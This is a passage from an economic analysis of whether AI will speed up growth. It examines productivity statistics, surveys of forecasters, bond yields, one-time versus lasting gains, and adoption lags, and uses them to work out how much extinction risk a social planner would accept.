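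Computing power is the first constraint. Some algorithmic improvements help only when companies train larger systems, so a shortage of chips can delay their benefits. Local opposition can also restrict the supply of computing power. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Suppose that thinking by people and AI agents accounts for a third of research effort and experiments account for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, ten times as much thinking raises total effort by 43%, and unlimited thinking raises it by 50%. If the elasticity is 1, ten times as much thinking more than doubles total effort.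 The study that tried to measure this elasticity was inconclusive, so every forecast of a software explosion lacks a reliable value for an important input. AI might also learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments.

An AI system can design a machine in an afternoon, but people or other machines still have to build it, test it and make the tools that produce it, which lengthens the generation time. If robots learn to do these steps, the feedback loops through chip production and the wider economy can begin to operate. This is why 5% automation outside software has such a large effect in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

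Businesses also have to adopt what AI makes possible. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies can grow for a time without much adoption because investors pay most of their bills, but eventually they need customers whose output has risen.

Revenue from AI buys more chips and data, which strengthens the original loop. In the full condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the economic channels add to the software channel. If the software channel currently has a strength of about 0.6, the economic channels would have to contribute 0.4 to bring the total to 1. The researchers have not estimated this contribution, partly because economic loops work more slowly.

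A planner therefore needs an estimate of how much software progress raises consumption growth. If AI research sped up dramatically but consumption growth rose only from 2% to 3%, the planner would accept no more risk than for any other technology that added one percentage point to growth.

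## What productivity data, forecasters and interest rates indicate

AI software has improved quickly, but the US economy has not clearly accelerated. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That rate is ordinary, and it is consistent with economists' forecasts of both modest gains and explosive growth.

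### Productivity so far

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can explain only part of that rise, because the current business cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Growth over the latest year was also no faster than the average for the cycle. Productivity grew faster in the third quarter, at an annualised 3.6%, but quarterly figures are unreliable, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

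AI's contribution so far is probably too small to see in productivity data. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume that in mid-2026 AI can help with 14% of work tasks, that people use it for a tenth of that work, and that it raises output by 35–57% where they do. With labour earning 60% of income, these inputs imply that AI has made the economy 0.25–0.4% more productive in total, before any extra investment. By comparison, the revision to the second-quarter data alone changed the measured level of output per hour by almost 0.2%.

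Spending on data centres makes the figures harder to interpret, because GDP counts a new data centre as output when a company builds it, even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that five large technology companies invested $448 billion in 2025, or about 1.5% of US GDP. If such spending rose by $200 billion in a year, it could add up to 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth, but it would add nothing if all the extra money went on imported chips. Output per hour is a better guide than GDP, because construction adds hours as well as output.

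Working data centres can raise output per hour even without a rise in TFP, because people have more equipment to work with. If the equipment lasts five years and investors need a return of 6.5%, each dollar of equipment has to produce about 26 cents a year. The 2025 investment would then add at most 0.4% to US output, and less if some of it replaces old servers or goes abroad. Only output beyond that amount would count as a TFP gain. TFP grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, close to its postwar average.

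Researchers can isolate AI's effects better by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. Karger and colleagues describe a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so weaker demand or a general slowdown in hiring might explain part of the fall. Even if the effect on jobs were clear, researchers could not tell from it how much AI had raised output.

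Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, which may be a sign of automation. Nordhaus treated a rising share for capital as one sign of an approaching growth explosion. But labour's share was already falling long before companies adopted generative AI, and the acceleration in productivity that he also looked for has not yet appeared.

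The data show that AI has not yet raised growth by several percentage points. They are much weaker evidence about growth over the next few years, as the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues illustrate.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme change | 32% higher | 15.4% |

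Until mid-2026, GDP in the three scenarios differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues chose the same starting point for all three scenarios and attached no probabilities to them. The scenarios therefore show that slow growth today is compatible with explosive growth later, but they give no reason to expect it. Productivity data from 2028 and 2029 would be far more useful than current data for telling the scenarios apart.

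### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute worked with Karger and other economists on the most detailed survey of AI and growth so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

Participants forecast average annual US GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

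The table gives the median forecasts, with ranges from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. For the last column, the researchers fitted curves to each person's answers and then pooled the curves.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | Range with rapid progress | Chance of growth above 10% with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5% |
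| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 7% |

Economists' overall growth forecasts are slightly above the usual official and private forecasts, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. For 2025–2029, economists expect growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. They give the rapid scenario a 14% chance. For 2045–2049, they expect total factor productivity to grow 1.5% a year overall and 2.5% a year if AI progress is rapid.

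No group's median growth forecast is close to 20–30%, even if machines can do most work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the economists' reasons. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and ageing populations and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

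Delays explain a low forecast for 2030 better than one for the late 2040s, when the machines would have been available for at least 15 years. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, because no economy has ever had machines that could do most kinds of work. The forecasts are more persuasive as a warning that the growth models may leave out obstacles.

Economists' forecasts also complicate the explanation from O'Neill and colleagues that estimates differ because people imagine different technologies. For growth to 2030, Karger and colleagues find that differences between AI scenarios account for only 5% of the total variation in the forecasts. The other 95% is variation within scenarios, most of which reflects each economist's own uncertainty. So knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 would not settle how fast the economy will grow. However, the calculation treats slow and moderate progress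 as one scenario, and the researchers capped extreme growth outcomes at 10%, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save, but not what will happen to GDP. Using the median answers, their model put GDP in 2030 about 8% higher than it would be without AI. If most of that gain came after mid-2026, AI would add around two percentage points a year to growth. In the other survey, which asked about growth directly, the public forecast 2.4% for 2025–2029, about the current rate. People may not work through what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may expect obstacles that the model omits.

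Nobody has a record of predicting the effects of human-level AI, including the respondents to both surveys. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical events. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed their survey, which closed before most of the AI systems of 2026 appeared.

The conditional forecasts can still be used in the welfare calculation. Subtracting 0.3 points for population growth lowers the economists' growth forecast from 3.5% to 3.2% per person and the AI experts' from 5.3% to 5%. If those rates began now and lasted forever, the standard case would give risk cutoffs of 1.7% and 3.2%, respectively, with γ = 2, or 8% and 18% with log utility.

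### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a different kind of forecast, from investors who lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. In the standard theory,

real interest rate = discount rate + γ × expected growth of consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one percentage point, because people also save less for a future they may not live to see. With the standard case's 2% discount rate and no extinction risk, the formula gives these rates.

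| Expected growth of consumption | Real interest rate, γ = 1 | Real interest rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 30% | 32% | 62% |

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to infer what investors expect from AI. The argument first appeared in an online post, where Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it.

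In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. That is far below the rates the formula gives for 10% or 30% growth, but also below the 4% it gives for ordinary growth with log utility. Since the formula overstates even normal interest rates, it is safer to ask how much rates would rise if investors came to expect faster growth.

The rise depends heavily on how confident investors are of fast growth. The next table, newly calculated from the same theory, shows how much the yield on a 30-year bond rises if investors see some chance that fast growth starts now and lasts 30 years, and expect 2% growth otherwise.

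| Chance of fast growth | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 30% growth, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 points | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 5.7 points | 7.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 100% | 8 points | 16 points | 28 points |

A 10% chance of explosive growth would raise the yield on a 30-year bond only slightly, by at most about a third of a percentage point. After 30 years of 10% growth, people would be 20 times as rich as today, so the bond's payment would be worth little to them. But even if the bond were almost worthless in that future, its value in the others would be unchanged, so a 10% chance of the boom lowers its price today by at most 10%. A 10% chance of extinction within the same period would have the same effect.

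Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they do little to rule out the economists' 14% chance of rapid AI progress. Even if such progress were certain to bring explosive growth, a 14% chance of it would raise the yield by at most half a percentage point, and government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a change of that size. Yields are also of little use in judging whether growth would be 10% or 30%, and a rise in yields could mean either that investors feared extinction or that they expected a boom.

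Bond prices may also not reflect beliefs about AI at all. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised, whatever they think of AI. An investor who expects a boom can bet against bonds, but might wait many years for other investors to agree. An investor who expects extinction has even less to gain, because nobody would be alive afterwards to collect the profits.

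The formula also assumes that savers will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, wages in office and professional work are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would be without AI, even though GDP is 32% higher.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, that economic growth can bring people more of what they already buy or products that do not exist yet. Someone who expects medicine to offer an extra decade of healthy life in 2050 has a strong reason to save for it. If AI mainly brings new goods like that, faster growth could lower interest rates.

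Estimates of the size of the effect also differ between theoretical models. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while GDP growth reaches 15.4%. They assume a fixed relationship between returns and the supply of capital, and do not model how much people choose to save. By contrast, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that interest rates could rise well before the technology arrives. In his model, households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of the automated labour, and competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If he is right, today's low rates are stronger evidence against an imminent transformation, though only against one that investors foresee.

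### Growth and danger have to come from the same scenario

Economists who weigh growth against extinction risk have to estimate both for the same kind of AI, whichever method they use to estimate growth. Jones notes that AI is probably most dangerous in the worlds where it raises living standards the most. A system that could run laboratories and factories without people might bring 10% growth and might also be able to overpower people, while a tool that drafts letters can do neither.

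O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Weighing that 10% against Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.66% would be a mistake, because his estimate is for much weaker AI. Combining 30% growth with the extinction risk from today's chatbots would be the opposite mistake and would make AI look far safer than the scenario justifies.

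In slides from July 2025, Jones ties both the 10% growth and the extinction risk to artificial general intelligence. He puts that risk between 0 and 2%, or between 0 and 10% in a more pessimistic version, with every value in the range equally likely. Only the average risk matters for expected welfare, and that average is 1% in the first version and 5% in the second. With γ = 2, the standard case's cutoff is 4.9%, which is above the first average and just below the second.

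Growth forecasts can also already include some of the catastrophe risk. Several economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues mentioned existential risk or social collapse as a possible drag on GDP under rapid progress. Since the cutoff formula accounts for extinction separately, using such a forecast without adjustment would count part of the risk twice. The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophes, which avoids the double counting, but they provide no estimate of extinction risk to use with the 15.4% growth.

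When several scenarios are possible, the planner should calculate welfare in each one and then average the results. The following example uses the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress. The growth rates and risks are invented, and γ is 2.

| Scenario | Chance | Growth | Extinction risk | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI progress | 86% | 2.5% | 0% | 327.8 |
| Rapid AI progress | 14% | 10% | 10% | 307.5 |
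| Both, weighted by their chances | | | 1.4% | 324.9 |
| No advanced AI | | 2% | 0% | 325 |

AI as a whole is very slightly worse than no AI, even though its overall risk of 1.4% is well below the 4.9% cutoff for 10% growth. Comparing those two figures is misleading because the fast growth occurs only in the dangerous scenario. The planner would do best to use AI while progress is ordinary and stop before it becomes dangerous, if that is possible. With log utility, the planner would accept both scenarios.

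## A one-time gain in output or permanently faster growth

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI raises growth permanently, but most published estimates cover only ten years. A forecast that AI will raise output by 7% within a decade, or about 0.68% a year, is compatible with two outcomes. Growth may return to its old rate after the decade, which would make the 7% a one-time gain in the level of output, or the extra 0.68% a year may continue, which would make it a permanent increase in the growth rate.

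The table shows consumption per person in both futures, with baseline growth of 2% and today's consumption set to 1.

| Years from now | No advanced AI | Level gain of 7% | Growth-rate gain of 0.68 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

In either case, people are 7% richer after ten years than they would be without AI. After a century, they are still 7% richer if AI raised output once, but almost twice as rich if it permanently raised the growth rate. Nobody could tell the two apart from the first decade's data. *How GenAI will change the world economy* warns that temporary and permanent rises in productivity growth can look the same in real time, and suggests that this may have misled policymakers during the internet boom.

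### The 7% and 0.66% estimates in the standard case

With γ = 2, a permanent 0.68 points of extra growth is worth 3.6 years of present-day consumption, which gives a cutoff of 1.1%. If the extra growth stops after T years, the planner keeps only part of that benefit:

share kept = 1 − e^(−(discount rate + growth with AI) × T)

For ten years, the share kept is 37%, the benefit falls to 1.35 years of consumption, and the cutoff falls to 0.4%. With log utility, growth drops out of the formula, leaving only the discount rate, and the share kept is 18%. The benefit then falls from 16.9 years to 3.1, and the cutoff from 4.6% to 0.9%.

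The next table applies the same method to other interpretations of the 7% estimate and to Acemoglu's 0.66%. It assumes that consumption rises by the same percentage as output or productivity.

| Reading | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% at once | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 7% over ten years, then no further gain | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.68 points a year for 40 years | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.68 points a year forever | 1.1% | 4.6% |
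| 0.66% at once | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 0.66% over ten years, then no further gain | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 0.066 points a year forever | 0.12% | 0.5% |

The choice of reading matters less with γ = 2 because the people who gain most from permanent growth would be rich even without it. Doubling the consumption of people living a century from now adds about 0.07 to their yearly utility, a tenth of what it adds with log utility. The choice matters more at lower discount rates. With log utility, AI-driven growth is worth 5.5 times as much under the permanent reading as under the ten-year reading at a discount rate of 2%, and 10.5 times as much at 1%.

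With γ = 2, only 7% of the gain from permanently faster growth arrives in the first ten years, the period the estimate covers. The rest depends on what the planner assumes about later decades.

One extra percentage point of growth forever is worth as much as an immediate 25% rise in consumption with γ = 2, or a 65% rise with log utility. A large enough one-time gain can therefore justify more risk than a permanent increase in growth.

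### What makes a gain last

The distinction between a one-time gain in output and permanently faster growth goes back to 1988 work by the economist Robert Lucas, which Erdil and Besiroglu use in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. AI that takes over a fixed set of tasks brings only a one-time gain, as Aghion and Bunel expect.

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) models the spread of generative AI year by year for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He multiplies the eventual productivity gain by the share of suitable tasks for which firms already use AI. AI therefore adds to growth only while that share or the eventual gain is still rising.

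In his projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.18 points in 2030 and a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032. The contribution then shrinks to around 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s. Output is 1.5% higher than it would be without AI in 2035, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075. A simple calculation roughly matches the 2075 figure. AI eventually affects about 15% of GDP and saves 40% of labour costs there, so if labour's share of costs is about 0.6, the gain is 3.6%.

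Arnon also finds a lasting rise in growth of a little under 0.04 percentage points, because AI enlarges the industries whose productivity was already growing fastest. This gain is less certain than the gain in the level of output. If customers want only a limited amount of what those industries sell, the industries' share of the economy shrinks instead, an effect known as Baumol's growth disease.

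One-time gains in output can be large. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move to the remaining jobs, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100, after which growth returns to its old rate. If this happened at once, the cutoffs in the standard case would be 7.1% with γ = 2 and 40% with log utility, compared with 4.9% and 36% for permanent growth of 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a one-time gain this large would look like explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade.

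Permanently faster growth requires a change in how the economy accumulates capital or ideas. Full automation changes how capital accumulates, because labour no longer limits output. In research, AI has to make total research effort *grow* faster, and a one-time improvement in researchers' productivity is not enough. Suppose the returns to research are 0.5 and AI doubles every researcher's productivity once. Technology ends up about 41% more advanced than it would have been (2^0.5 = 1.41), but ideas become harder to find and growth gradually returns to its old rate.

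This is a problem for an estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. They assume that AI makes office and professional workers 30% more productive and that such work makes up 60% of the economy, so AI raises output by 18% over ten years. A second scenario permanently adds one percentage point to growth, because more efficient workers also innovate faster. But with returns of 0.5, a one-time rise of 30% in research effort would eventually raise technology by 14% and then stop adding to growth. Growth stays higher only if AI keeps adding to research effort, or if ideas do not get harder to find.

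The climate-economy model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lies between these two cases. AI adds to TFP growth, but a given amount of AI output adds less as productivity rises, because ideas get harder to find. If, for example, AI added 0.68 percentage points to growth at first and this contribution halved every 20 years, output would eventually be about 22% higher. The cutoffs would then be 0.65% with γ = 2 and 1.7% with log utility.

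### What each estimate supports

Most published estimates support only a one-time gain in output. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, who set out the 7% figure in Goldman Sachs's *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), also calculate the effect of slower adoption. The yearly boost to US productivity growth is about half as large if the gains take 20 years and a third as large if they take 30, because the same total gain is spread over more years.

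According to Cunningham's summary, Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used an even shorter horizon, forecasting a productivity gain of about 1% for Europe over five years, because their method cannot capture AI's long-term effects. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues use a scenario by Korinek and Suh with 18% growth. That is an increase in the growth rate itself, but it occurs only if AI automates all work.

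The next table gives the cutoffs for each estimate as it was originally described, but with the standard case's 2% baseline. Acemoglu makes no forecast beyond the decade, so the table assumes that his estimated productivity gain lasts but doesn't grow afterward.

| Estimate | Gain | Lasting change in growth | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% over ten years | None assumed | 0.04% | 0.09% |
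| Arnon | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | Just under 0.04 points | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 7% over ten years | None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Baily and colleagues, level only | 18% over ten years | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Baily and colleagues, level and growth | 18% over ten years | 1 point | 2.2% | 8.5% |

With γ = 2, the acceptable risk is little more than 2% even in the most optimistic row. With log utility, three quarters of the 8.5% in that row comes from the extra percentage point of permanent growth, the assumption with the least evidence.

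### Errors in converting the estimates

The most common error is to divide a ten-year total by ten and extend the result forever. O'Neill and colleagues do this with Acemoglu's estimate, turning a GDP gain of about 1.25% over ten years into 0.12% a year with no end date. In their scenario based on Goldman Sachs, by contrast, the extra growth of 0.68% a year ends after 2035. The error is still small in 2050, where their graph stops, with output about 3% above trend instead of 1.25%. If the lines continued, the Acemoglu scenario, which they call "modest growth", would overtake the Goldman Sachs scenario around 2080. In the standard case, the missing end date raises the cutoff from 0.08% to 0.23% with γ = 2, and from 0.16% to 0.9% with log utility.

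Combining temporary and permanent growth in a single column of yearly rates can lead to the same mistake. Cunningham's comparison lists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek at 2.8 extra percentage points of growth a year, apparently the sum of 1.8 points from the one-time gain in output and one point of lasting growth. Only the lasting one point continues after the first decade. A planner who extended all 2.8 points forever would get a risk cutoff of 17% with log utility, twice the correct 8.5%.

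Treating a TFP gain as a GDP gain usually understates the benefit, because it leaves out the extra investment that follows a rise in productivity. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assume that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, about 16% in total, and in their model GDP is almost 30% higher at the end. Replacing Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% with the corresponding GDP gain of 1.16% raises the cutoff for an immediate gain from 0.05% to 0.09% with γ = 2, and from 0.09% to 0.16% with log utility. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because people cannot consume the part of the extra GDP that pays for the equipment.

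Treating a peak growth contribution as a permanent rate makes the risk cutoffs too high. In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points, but it averages 0.15 in the decade to 2035 and falls steeply later. A permanent 0.2-point contribution would give cutoffs of 0.4% and 1.4%, more than double those from his full path.

Even Goldman Sachs's numbers are hard to convert. The 2023 report expects AI to add 1.4 points a year to world productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 15%, yet its headline gain in world GDP is 7%. The later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* mentions a long-run gain in world GDP of up to 15%. A 15% gain spread over ten years would roughly double the cutoffs, to 0.8% and 1.8%.

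The same article forecasts that AI will add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034, less than the 1.5 points in Goldman's baseline scenario for productivity. One reason is that ordinary growth forecasts already include technological progress, much of it from computers and software, so adding the full effect of AI would count some of that progress twice. The standard case may also double-count, since its 2% baseline comes from a period in which new technologies repeatedly raised productivity.

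### Repeated waves of automation

That history also suggests how one-time gains could add up to lasting growth. Electricity and computers each raised growth for a time, but new technologies kept arriving and average growth stayed near 2%. If AI brought a new wave of automation every decade, each with a 7% gain, consumption would follow the growth-rate path in the first table.

Four waves over 40 years would provide 85% of the benefit of permanently faster growth with γ = 2, but only 55% with log utility. For a planner with γ = 2, most of the benefit therefore depends only on AI repeating its first success three times, which is much easier to believe than permanently faster growth.

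Acemoglu's estimate implies that gains could continue after the first decade. He assumes firms adopt AI for 23% of the exposed tasks in ten years. At that pace, they would need another 33 years to reach the rest, and the total gain would be about 2.9%. The cutoffs would then be 0.10% and 0.27%, well above those for a gain that stops after a decade. But firms presumably start with the tasks where AI saves the most, so later adoption would add less unless AI improved enough to do new kinds of work.

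Economists have modelled ways for one wave of automation to cause the next. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, which lets firms automate more tasks and produce more. Combined with investment in machines, this loop leads to explosive growth in the long run. Automation can be rapid at first, but automating almost all tasks takes a long time. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) links the level of technology to the share of work that machines do. This link cannot sustain growth on its own, because the share stops rising once machines do every task. In the model, research therefore also creates new tasks, and growth from automation fades without enough innovation to match.

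How much AI adds to growth depends on what would have happened without it. Other technologies might have produced their own waves, and if AI only takes their place, it adds nothing to growth. But if those other sources of progress are running out, AI could bring a growth-rate gain even though measured growth never rises. Suppose growth would fall to 1.5% without AI and stay at 2% with it. The cutoffs would then be 1.1% with γ = 2 and 3.6% with log utility.

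Later waves could also reduce growth. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) considers tasks that let beginners learn from experts. Automating other work raises output and may raise growth. But when machines take over the tasks beginners learn from, fewer people acquire expertise, and long-run growth can fall even though output rises at first. The outcome depends partly on whether AI also lets each expert supervise more work. A small slowdown would cancel an ordinary level gain. The planner would gain nothing from an immediate 7% rise in consumption if yearly growth fell from 2% to 1.74% with γ = 2, or to 1.86% with log utility.

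## How quickly the growth gains arrive

The 4.9% cutoff for AI that brings 10% growth is based on consumption growing at that rate from the day people adopt the technology. In practice, firms first have to buy a system, connect it to their own records, train their staff and change who does what. Some uses need a regulator's approval, and others need chips, power stations or robots that nobody has built yet.

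### The productivity J-curve

Economic statistics omit much of the work of installing a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this can lower measured productivity at first, even if the technology is useful. In the paper's example, a company moves its sales online, and its employees produce fewer goods while they build the ordering software and teach customers to use it. The company gains valuable know-how, but statisticians see only the same inputs and less output.

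Suppose a firm that makes goods worth $100 million assigns 5% of its resources to building know-how for a year. Its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the know-how it created is worth $5 million. When the know-how later raises sales, statisticians see more output from the same workers and equipment, and overstate productivity growth. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises in a J shape.

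For growth rates, the error is

understatement of TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

The error in measured TFP growth is largest while investment is rising quickly, and it disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate. Five large technology companies invested about 1.5% of US GDP in 2025. As an illustration, if each of those dollars came with two dollars of hidden investment, and investment grew 30 percentage points faster than the stock of equipment, official figures would understate TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. Measured TFP growth has been about 1%, so the true rate would be nearly twice as high.

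Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. For AI to explain the whole slowdown in US GDP growth by 2017, companies would have needed $107 billion of hidden investment that year, or $2.70–4.10 for each dollar of measured AI investment. They consider that ratio plausible because an earlier study found up to $11.80 of market value per dollar of computer equipment. But they doubt that AI could explain much of the slowdown before 2017, when companies had invested far less in it.

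Share prices also rise when investors expect monopoly profits or are too optimistic, so this method can count a bubble as hidden assets. Weak productivity figures are no evidence of a coming boom, because a technology that achieves little would produce them too.

Part of the dip is real for the welfare calculation. Work such as reorganising a sales department doesn't itself produce anything people can consume, so they may have less to consume while firms prepare, even if true productivity is rising.

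### Electricity and computers

Electricity took around thirty years to raise productivity, and computers were about as slow. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Computers took nearly three decades to produce a productivity boom, and most of the gains came between 1995 and 2004. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a set of workshop slides, reports that productivity growth then slowed in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. If AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its boom would come in the early 2050s.

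The hidden investment continued long after offices had bought computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for hidden investment related to research, software and hardware, and estimated that US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years.

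### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", which includes office work such as marketing and accounting.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption on the old question rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% of firms in the year to September 2025. On the new question, it was about 18% at the end of 2025. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that adoption almost doubled within a few months. In manufacturing, the change of question alone raised reported use by 159%.

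Growth on the new question has been slower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. According to the trade publication TechInformed, a July working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter. Firms' forecasts have become more accurate. In 2023, they expected adoption to rise by more than a quarter within six months, but it rose by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, close to the share that did.

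Counting the firms that use AI gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that firms using AI employ 32% of workers. In a survey of executives, which Allen also covers, that share was 78%. Executives may know more about their firms' use of AI, but may also feel pressure to report it. In a third survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

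There is little direct evidence on how long AI use takes to raise output. According to TechInformed, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity over three years. These results could mean that the lag is long, or that most firms use AI too little for it to affect productivity.

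### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI might spread faster than electricity or computers because it can do part of the installation work. An AI agent can connect software to a company's records, rewrite the company's procedures and train its staff. These tasks are among the hidden investments behind the J-curve. Most offices also already have the computers and internet connections they need, whereas factories had to install new motors and wiring to use electricity. Growiec and Prettner add that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI, because firms that rely on slower human judgement may lose customers to faster rivals.

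However, some steps depend on construction or on the law. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, and say that building enough computing power may take a long time. They also consider tasks that society reserves for people even when machines could do them, such as the work of judges and priests. Electric grids and cooling could also cause delays, even if, as Growiec and Prettner assume, investment eventually overcomes such limits.

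Suppose a hospital needs ten years to make full use of AI, with five years for software and new procedures, two for approvals and three for construction, one after another. If AI made the software and procedural work ten times as fast, the project would still take five and a half years. Doing the steps at the same time could then save more time than speeding up the software work further.

Rapid adoption is therefore most likely in office work that needs no new equipment or permission. Even there, faster work may not lead to much more output. Programmers' releases, for example, increased less than the amount of code they wrote.

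### How models describe the ramp-up

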